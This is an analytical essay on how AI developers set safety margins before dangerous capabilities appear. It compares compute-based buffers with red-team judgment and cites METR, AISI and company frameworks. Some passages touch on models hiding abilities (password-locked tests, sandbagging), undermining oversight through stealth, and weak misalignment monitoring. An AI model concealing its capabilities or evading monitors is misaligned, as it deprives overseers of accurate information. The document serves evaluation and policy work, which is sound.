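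In the earlier example, the danger was at 60 units for the testers but between 9.5 and 38 units for an attacker with ten times their inference compute, depending on the exchange rate. A developer could turn that range into instructions.

| Model's effective compute | What the range implies | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 units | The danger is more than 4x away at every rate | Test again after 4x |
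| 2.4 to 9.5 units | The danger may be less than 4x away | Test sooner |
| 9.5 to 38 units | The model may or may not be dangerous | Depends on how cautious the developer is |
| Above 38 units | The model is dangerous at every rate | Apply stronger safeguards |

The right action is clear in three of the four rows. The exception is the third, where the range includes "no margin left". A developer who acts on the unfavourable end of that range applies the stronger safeguards from 9.5 units. At 9x growth a year, going from 9.5 to 38 units takes about seven and a half months, so the safeguards would be in place before the model needed them for at most that long. Stating the assumption also shows what to measure next. If experiments narrowed the exchange rate to between 2.5x and 4x, the uncertain period would run from 15 to 24 units and last about two and a half months.

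But the 60 is also a guess. If the danger for the testers could be anywhere from 20 to 180 units, the uncertain range runs from about 3 to 114 units and lasts almost 20 months. A company could release and replace several models in that time, and planning for the unfavourable end would require the strongest safeguards for all of them. The company will be tempted to plan for a less extreme case, perhaps one that it thinks has a 10% chance of being too optimistic. Choosing 10% over 1% is a decision about acceptable risk, which again requires judgment.

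A written rule can still control how people use that judgment. Anthropic's first policy required a pause in training if an alarm went off before the company was prepared, so anyone who wanted to continue had to argue for it while training was stopped. Without such a rule, training continues while those who want a pause make their case.

This is an advantage of writing things down, but little of it comes from the 6x figure. A rule to "pause when a model passes half of these tasks" would have the same effect without mentioning compute. When the range is wide, the defenders' argument supports writing down an alarm and a response more strongly than it supports stating the distance between the alarm and the danger as a multiple of compute.

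### Compute thresholds in law

Governments use compute for a more modest purpose. The European Union uses a threshold of 10²⁵ physical operations to identify models that deserve closer attention. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ such operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts.

The article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would require every model above the threshold to be tested for dangerous capabilities, but would restrict a model only because of its test results. If a new generation of models proved harmless, regulators could raise the threshold. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests, and startups would struggle to pay for them.

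Even a filter can become outdated. Kaplan reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A filter at that level would have missed them. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. The problem is less serious for effective compute, which accounts for better methods.

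The two uses of compute also fail in different ways. If a legal filter is too low, developers test some harmless models unnecessarily. If it is too high, the law doesn't require a test, though the developer may still run one. If a safety buffer is too small, the developer has run its test and wrongly believes the model is safe.

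## The case for allowances judged by red teams

A developer can have expert red teamers judge the safety margin instead of stating it as a multiple of compute. The testers try to draw out as much of the dangerous capability as they can, judge how much further a determined user could get, and set the alert threshold low enough to cover the difference. If they can't show that the model falls well short of the dangerous capability, the developer adopts its stronger safeguards earlier.

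Testers can learn things from a failed attempt that scores and estimates of effective compute leave out. Suppose two models fail the same long hacking exercise. One never worked out how the target network was set up, while the other worked out every step of the attack but hit its output limit before finishing. Both score zero, and they may have the same effective compute, but an attacker who could pay for more output could succeed with the second model.

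### From failed tasks to an allowance

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for this kind of work in March 2024. METR (2024) wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra elicitation, without testers having to do all of that elicitation first. It wrote the guidelines with autonomous action in mind but considers much of the procedure useful for other dangers.

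Testers start with two sets of tasks, one for practice and one for the final score. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best supporting software they have. Then they study why it still fails the practice tasks and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count the task as passed |
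| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of text | Treat it as spurious, or try to cure it in practice and let later failures stand |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to cure it in practice and let later failures stand |

The allowance comes from correcting the spurious failures. Suppose a model passes 6 of 20 final tasks, a raw score of 30%. The testers judge 5 of the 14 failures to be spurious, 3 to be tradeoffs and 6 to be real. Counting the spurious failures as passes raises the score to 55%, and counting the tradeoffs as well raises it to 70%. Either score would trigger an alert set at 50%. But if the testers had judged two of the spurious failures to be real and still counted the tradeoffs as failures, the score would have been 45%, too low to trigger the alert.

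METR's guidelines limit this discretion. Testers must explain every failed run in writing, and an outside reviewer can compare the explanation with the transcript. Testers may exclude or repeat faulty runs, but METR treats a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence of gaming. If a model does badly even on easy tasks, the elicitation may be at fault. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the user supplies a password. If testers can't recover an ability they know is there, they have little reason to trust their verdict on a new model.

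At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they calculated is large enough to allow for more elicitation, scale and time. So the procedure can still include a calculated margin, but named people have to vouch for it. METR recommends checking the declarations later by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the model's eventual performance with the forecast. Expert judgments recorded this way can be corrected, which is what defenders of written numbers ask for.

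METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month, but warned that the result could be too low or too high. At 9x growth a year, effective compute grows 1.2x in that month, so testing uses up a little of any margin. METR also studied how much its own improvements raised the performance of AI agents, so that testers could make very approximate numerical estimates of what further elicitation would add.

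### Google's tracked capability levels

Google's current framework, version 3.1, leaves more of the margin to judgment than its first one did. It centers on critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each level, Google sets an alert threshold to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Google once tied this threshold to a 6x buffer, but may now base it on test results, expert assessments and other information.

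In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels below the critical ones to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post updated to cover the change. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that a tracked level marks an ability that is dangerous in itself, though less so than a critical one, while an alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a critical level.

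Google has defined two tracked levels. One covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks causing significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth (getting around basic oversight) and situational awareness (finding and using facts about the model's own surroundings). A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards.

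Google's staff test how close a model is to a tracked level and consult inside and outside experts as needed. If the model has reached that level, they develop safeguards in proportion to the harm and assess the remaining risk. For stealth and situational awareness, they repeat the assessment periodically and include risks from Google's own use of the model. Safeguards at a tracked level also make it less serious to misjudge how far the model is from the critical level, because the developer has done part of the work before the model gets close.

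The levels are loosely defined. The CBRN tracked level differs from the critical level only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the GovAI commentary criticises Google for not explaining the distinction. Two testers with identical results could therefore place a model at different levels. According to the commentary, it is also unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. A company that replaces a formula with judgment needs to specify who makes the final decision.

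Google also relies on judgment to decide when to test again. After a model's first release, Google fully assesses a later version if it has meaningfully new or better capabilities and staff believe the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

This flexibility lets Google vary the allowance by danger. Outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a harmful ability than Google's testers do, so Google's tests need to be conservative. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than its own staff, so for that danger it can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work. The allowance for outsiders' extra effort might therefore be large for hacking and close to zero for AI research, whereas a single 6x buffer would be the same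 for both.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, the stronger protections applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

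Anthropic had begun preparing before it tested Opus 4. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need these protections, but it had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to gain practice with them.

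The tests of Opus 4 gave further grounds for caution, because the model clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some CBRN proxy tasks and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers. Some outside testers reported that it "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had improved more modestly and did not approach the thresholds of concern, so Anthropic kept it under the lower ASL-2 standard.

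Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. It concluded that the model did not require the stricter ASL-4. The new measures included more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, along with automated filters that block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further evaluation showed that the model had not passed the threshold.

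Anthropic based the decision on proxy tasks, comparisons with earlier models and the reactions of experts. None of its published reasons involves an estimate of effective compute, although the 4x rule in its policy could have affected when the tests took place. To use a compute-equivalent buffer instead, Anthropic would have needed to know roughly where the danger began, which remained unclear even after the randomised trial it ran later.

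The case shows that a developer can act on expert judgment without waiting for proof of danger. But Anthropic had planned the safeguards before the red-teamers reported, and it could release the model on schedule with them. A case in which testers' doubts delayed a launch that managers wanted would be better evidence of whether an allowance stated in words can restrain a company. Anthropic also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Testers who wait for a firm answer may therefore get it too late, which is a reason to act as soon as they can no longer rule out the danger.

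### Verdicts without reasons

Critics of company safety reports object that developers rarely explain why a model that does well on tests of dangerous capabilities is still safe. In 2025 OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of its o3 model, which did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why such results meant they couldn't yet do so. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably get users past the hardest stages of building a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming, but published scores only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

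The way Anthropic distinguished Sonnet 4 from Opus 4 drew a similar complaint. The company listed thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on. It stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that alone doesn't establish that Sonnet 4 was safe, since a model weaker than one that may be dangerous can still be dangerous.

Each company could still rely on judgment and answer these complaints by publishing the result that would have changed its mind and explaining what its experts saw in the model's failures that the scores don't show. Replacing the verdict with a figure would not be enough, because readers can't check the unexplained 6x in Anthropic's first policy any more than they can check an unexplained "not yet dangerous".

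Some of the reasoning has to stay private. Anthropic withheld details of the weapons scenarios it had prioritised, so as not to encourage misuse. Outside evaluators can examine such material on the public's behalf, but the public then has to trust the evaluators. Writing about loss of control over AI, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers should not have to trust an evaluator's judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only an overall verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and a company can more easily get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, but accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time will prevent full disclosure.

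Even a long explanation can leave the size of a risk vague if every step is in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose one reader takes these to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and a 75% chance of mitigation, which gives a 0.25% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another reader, who takes them to mean 10% and 55%, gets 4.5%, 18 times as high. The overall ratings are also vague. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment has risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, but a reader can't tell from the words whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold.

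### Tests that might miss the danger

METR raised a more serious doubt in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

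The review was fairly lightweight. Its three authors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing.

A verdict of "low" is weak evidence of low risk if the method would probably return it even when the risk was high. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and the method returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also returns "low" in 30% of high-risk cases, a "low" verdict cuts the suspicion to about 3%. If it returns "low" in 90% of high-risk cases, the suspicion only falls to 9.5%. Even a perfect explanation of the company's reasoning would not make the method more likely to detect high risk.

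A safety margin expressed in compute would also be wrong if it were measured from a test that misses an ability. Explaining the judgment helps others find such a weakness, as METR did by reading Anthropic's argument. If Anthropic had given only a rating of "low", the reviewers would have had no reasoning to examine.

Two other METR reviews concern the risk that AI models automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument from February 2026 that the catastrophic risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR had seen some non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other internal data. In a review published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks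 from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

An alert threshold should make it clear when to raise an alert, but in this case well-informed experts could say only that a crossing was plausible. METR had unusually good access, so missing explanations can't account for the uncertainty. Some of it comes from relying on judgment, at least when the threshold describes a broad ability rather than a test score. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by tying the threshold to a particular result, but that result may be a poorer guide to the danger.

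### Combining judgment with numbers

A developer can keep the expert judgment and add numbers where they make that judgment easier to check. Suppose the testers get a model through the third of five stages of a simulated cyberattack. They might write, "A skilled outside group could probably reach stage four. We put the chance of reaching stage five within six months at 10%." The words record what the testers saw, and giving a probability keeps one reader from taking "unlikely" to mean 2% and another from taking it to mean 30%.

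The 10% forecast may have no better basis than a 6x buffer, but it is easier to test. The developer can do what METR recommends and give a second team six months to beat the first team's result. If that team reaches stage five, the forecast counts as a miss. The developer can directly test a 6x buffer only when a model becomes dangerous, and perhaps not even then. The forecast needs to be about a test rather than a real attack, because good safeguards may prevent the attack that would have proved the testers wrong.

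A track record takes time to build. If a team makes ten separate forecasts, each giving a 10% chance of a miss, it should expect about one miss. Even a calibrated team has a 7% chance of three or more misses, so three would raise doubts without proving that the team is overconfident. A developer that releases only a few major models a year would need to forecast several dangers, or pool its forecasts with other companies', to learn much from the results.

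The probability also helps the developer decide in advance when to act. The developer might apply stronger safeguards whenever the testers put the chance of reaching stage five above 5%. In this example it would apply them immediately, even though nobody had shown that the model could complete the attack. The testers would estimate the chance, and senior managers would be responsible for choosing the 5% threshold.

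None of this determines when the red team should test again. The simplest schedule is a fixed interval, such as every six months, which requires no estimate of effective compute and is easy for outsiders to verify. To cover periods of faster progress, a developer can also require a new test when effective compute has grown by a set factor, such as 4x, as in Anthropic's Version 2.2. The red team then judges how far the model is from danger, and the 4x figure determines only how long that judgment remains valid.

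## Do dangerous capabilities appear gradually as compute grows?

Both the 4x interval and the 6x buffer depend on the assumption that dangerous abilities don't arrive too suddenly as effective compute grows. Most studies of how abilities respond to compute have been on harmless ones such as arithmetic.

### Sudden abilities and how testers score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better from about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but didn't improve until about 10²³ operations.

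Another example was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing after about 5 × 10²³ operations, while Google's PaLM beat chance after about 2.5 × 10²⁴. That 5x gap in raw compute is smaller than a 6x buffer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. A test that demands the exact answer to a sum gives no credit for four correct digits out of five. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets an L-digit answer right with probability of about p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even when p rises steadily.

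"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the sudden jump in performance at larger model sizes became a smooth improvement. Using more test questions, it also found that the smaller models were slightly better than chance, which a short test couldn't detect. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

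Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. They found models' loss improved on several tasks while accuracy was still flat. But they thought scoring could explain only part of the pattern, because performance also jumped on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

### Why an attack can go from failing to succeeding

An attacker gets no partial credit either. Suppose an attack has 20 equally hard steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that is 80% reliable at each step completes the attack 1% of the time. At 95% reliability it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. The model would have improved steadily, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, and would also be able to do something it couldn't do before, as Wei and colleagues argue.

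To illustrate what this means for a safety margin, suppose the error rate at each step halves whenever effective compute grows 4x.

| Effective compute | Errors per step | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| 4x | 10% | 12% | 73% |
| 16x | 5% | 36% | 99% |
| 64x | 2.5% | 60% | over 99% |
| 400x | 1% | 82% | over 99% |

If an attacker has only one attempt, the danger grows slowly enough that a developer testing at every 4x increase in compute would notice it. But if the attacker can try ten times, the chance of success rises from 11% to 73% between one test and the next. Anthropic's first policy allowed ten tries, which is closer to the second case.

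A small test can also miss the early part of the increase. At the 1x level, a team that runs the whole attack 20 times has a 79% chance of seeing no successes. It would need about 260 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Scoring each step separately takes far fewer trials, because a few dozen are enough to reveal a 20% error rate.

Step scores can even give an estimate of the buffer. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of coding problems before it had finished training the model. It used only models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. The curve had roughly this form:

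−ln(success rate) = A / C^α

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants to estimate. If every step of an attack follows this law and the steps are independent, an attack with n steps follows it too, with nA in place of A. An attack with twice as many steps therefore needs 2^(1/α) times as much compute to reach the same success rate.

Suppose the dangerous capability is completing a 20-step attack, and the alarm is completing a 10-step version of it. If α is 0.25, the two are 16x apart in compute. If α is 0.5, they are only 4x apart, and the developer would have to set the alarm at an 8-step version to get a buffer of just over 6x.

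The estimate fails if one step is much harder than the others. For example, a model might be 99% reliable at each of 19 steps but only 2% reliable at the last. Its average reliability of 94% would suggest a 30% chance of completing the attack, but the actual chance is under 2%. If the next model reaches 99% on that step too, the average rises by only five points while the success rate jumps to 82%. Changing the scoring would not remove that jump, because the model has learned something new. Testers who measured each step separately would know which one was missing, but they would not know how much more compute the model needed to learn it.

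Barnett and Thiergart warn that even a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may not be safe, because it might learn what it lacks from instructions and examples in its prompt.

### How well researchers can predict test scores

OpenAI's success with GPT-4 isn't typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 language tests and found that scores on 39% of them improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores were too noisy to show a trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped. Small changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different body of text, could alter the trend completely.

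In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained part of why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. A score depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong answer 5%. A larger model might give them 20% and 25%. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, researchers would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

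*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that test scores have been much noisier than loss and harder to forecast reliably. But it cites work by Krajewski and colleagues (2025) showing that, under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. These findings are compatible if prediction works best when researchers change only the amount of compute. Developers usually change the data and the later training too, which can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

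*Prescriptive Scaling* studies the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average. That suits safety work, because a developer needs to know what the most capable user could get from a model. The paper also describes a complication in earlier research: giving every model extra training on the tested task can make scores look more predictable, but it introduces confounding effects that depend on when the models were made.

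*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts scores from richer information about a model than its compute or loss, without assuming that one formula can describe every task. It still calls reliable prediction a challenge. Before an ability appears, models of different sizes score the same on the test, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. This is usually the case for a dangerous capability that no model has yet reached.

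Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial way round this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. When they fine-tuned small models on a task the models couldn't yet do, the ability appeared at a smaller scale than usual, and using more examples reduced that scale further. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to almost no fine-tuning to estimate the scale at which an ordinary model would acquire the ability. They tried the method on four standard tests, including school mathematics problems and general knowledge questions, and in some cases accurately predicted whether models trained with up to 4x more compute would have the ability.

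The 4x range happens to match Anthropic's evaluation interval. A developer that could repeat the result for hacking or biology would have direct evidence that its next test would come in time, though that evidence would not cover a full 6x buffer. But a result that holds "in some cases" is a weak basis for a safety rule, and the method needs training examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart, discussing models that hide their abilities, point out that there are no such examples for attacks that people haven't thought of.

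### METR's time horizons

The evidence on more dangerous skills comes mostly from software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a professional's time, and the agent usually finishes faster.

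Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Repeated doubling looks more like steady growth than unpredictable jumps, which supports the approximate continuity that Shah and colleagues assume.

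The growth rate of METR's time horizons doesn't depend much on how analysts treat the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

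The rate has changed, however. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. The latest figure is equivalent to a doubling time of about 110 days. A developer that planned with the 196-day rate would expect the horizon to grow 3.6x in a year, but at 110 days it grows 10x. The change was gradual, at least at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. He saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded some kinds of training.

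Forecasters have found it hard to tell whether such a change is under way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The November estimate of 27 hours, which used different tasks, is close to the original forecast.

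Other growth curves also fit the record, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* extrapolates three of them. These curves reach a one-month horizon between November 2027 and September 2028, and a 125-year horizon between December 2029 and July 2032. So the record supports short forecasts better than long ones, and setting a margin requires only a short forecast.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that the steps were equal. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10x increases. If a capability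 became dangerous at 30 minutes, a developer that set an alarm at 3 minutes would get far less warning than it would expect from a 10x margin.

The average also doesn't show how performance changes on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If models commonly switch from always failing a task to always passing it, but at different times for different tasks, the average over 200 tasks will still rise smoothly. Someone planning a cyberattack cares about one kind of task, and the smooth trend doesn't show when models will be able to do it.

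### The UK's hardest cyber range

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the models try to attack. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company network and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run.

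Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive said that staff had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Specialists who judged the difficulty without a compute multiple were therefore also surprised.

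The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions make it harder to say how dangerous the models are outside the laboratory, but they don't explain why the Astra models always succeeded and Sol never did.

Steady improvement could explain the change from no successes to twelve out of twelve. Suppose Sol had ten attempts and the break-in took 20 equally hard steps. At the 95% level, ten failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, or 93% reliability at each step. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a rate as low as 78%, or just under 99% a step. The change could therefore reflect a fivefold fall in the error rate per step. At the illustrative rate used earlier, with errors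 halving for every 4x of effective compute, that would take about 28x. Progress could be gradual in compute and still carry a developer past a 4x interval and a 6x buffer between one model and the next.

Results on a more finely graded test support this reading. The security company Irregular tested the same two generations on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 hacking challenges grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The improvement was sharp, but Sol clearly had some of the relevant skills.

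An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, also produced intermediate results. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the steps were equally hard, the success rate per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%. Ten attempts per version are too few to be sure that the later version was better, since two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

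Shorter tests showed which models were getting close to completing a full attack. gentic.news reports AISI's results on expert-level exercises in which a model must find and exploit a single weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4%, Mythos 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. At that point only Mythos and GPT-5.5 had completed the full attack, The Last Ones, which they did in some of their attempts. On average, they scored about 20 points higher on the exercises than the other two models.

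OpenAI also had warning signs before the Zero Energy results. It had already rated Sol "High" for cyber capability, and after preliminary tests of Astra, it said it could not rule out "Critical", the more serious level. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. So the dangerous ability had precursors in this case, contrary to the worst case that Barnett and Thiergart describe, though it may have followed them within a single model generation.

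### Time and model versions are not compute

Neither METR's trend nor AISI's results measure the distance that a safety margin describes, though they seem to support opposite answers. METR plots its horizons against release dates, and AISI compares one named model with another. Measuring that distance would require plotting the same abilities against effective compute.

METR's trend is equally compatible with effective compute growing 9x or 81x a year, but the two rates imply very different gains within a 4x interval. At 9x a year, effective compute grows 1.9x in the time METR's horizon takes to double, so a 4x interval contains a little over two doublings, and a model's horizon might go from 10 hours to 43. At 81x a year, the same interval contains only about one doubling, and the horizon would go from 10 hours to 21.

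The cyber ranges leave a similar uncertainty. AISI reported the first complete success on The Last Ones in April 2026 and tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November. If the first result was a warning of the second, it came about seven months ahead. In that time, effective compute would have grown 3.6x at a rate of 9x a year, or 13x at 81x a year, so a 6x buffer could have been too large or too small. The comparison is rough because the models came from different companies and AISI can test only the models it receives.

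The gap in effective compute between Sol and Astra is uncertain for the same reason. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has improved much faster since early 2026, so the Astra models may have many times Sol's effective compute. If the gap was 30x, the cyber results are what gradual improvement would produce. If it was 3x, a developer that followed a 4x rule exactly could have gone from a model that always failed to one that always succeeded without a test in between.

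### The missing evidence on biology

There seems to be no comparable public record for biological weapons, in which one realistic task is repeated on many successive models. Developers have published scores on quizzes and other proxy tasks, and some have compared novices who use a model with novices who don't. These comparisons are slow and expensive, and their results depend on the participants as well as the model.

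Human trials also need many participants to detect gradual change. Suppose an older model lets 10% of novices complete a laboratory task and a newer one lets 20% do so. With 50 novices in each group, a standard statistical test would detect the difference less than a third of the time, so the developer could report no significant change. If the success rate then doubled again, the next trial might make the capability seem to have appeared suddenly.

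Evidence from hacking is a poor substitute for evidence from biology, because laboratory work is harder to check than code and depends partly on manual skill. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A developer would need separate evidence to use a buffer for biology that was justified for hacking.

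### An experiment that would settle the question

To plot dangerous abilities directly against effective compute, a developer could train a series of models by one method, each with twice the effective compute of the one before, and give them all the same later training. The smaller models together would cost less to train than the largest one. Developers already train series like this to estimate effective compute, so testing would be the main added expense.

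Before testing each model, staff would predict in writing how often it would complete each step of an attack and the whole attack. Testers would then measure both rates, using the same tools, inference compute and number of attempts for every model. The most important result would be the gap between the first model to pass the warning test and the first to complete the dangerous task. With models 2x apart, the measured gap could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The developer would therefore need a measured gap of 16x to be sure the true gap exceeded 6x, unless it trained extra models near the two crossing points.

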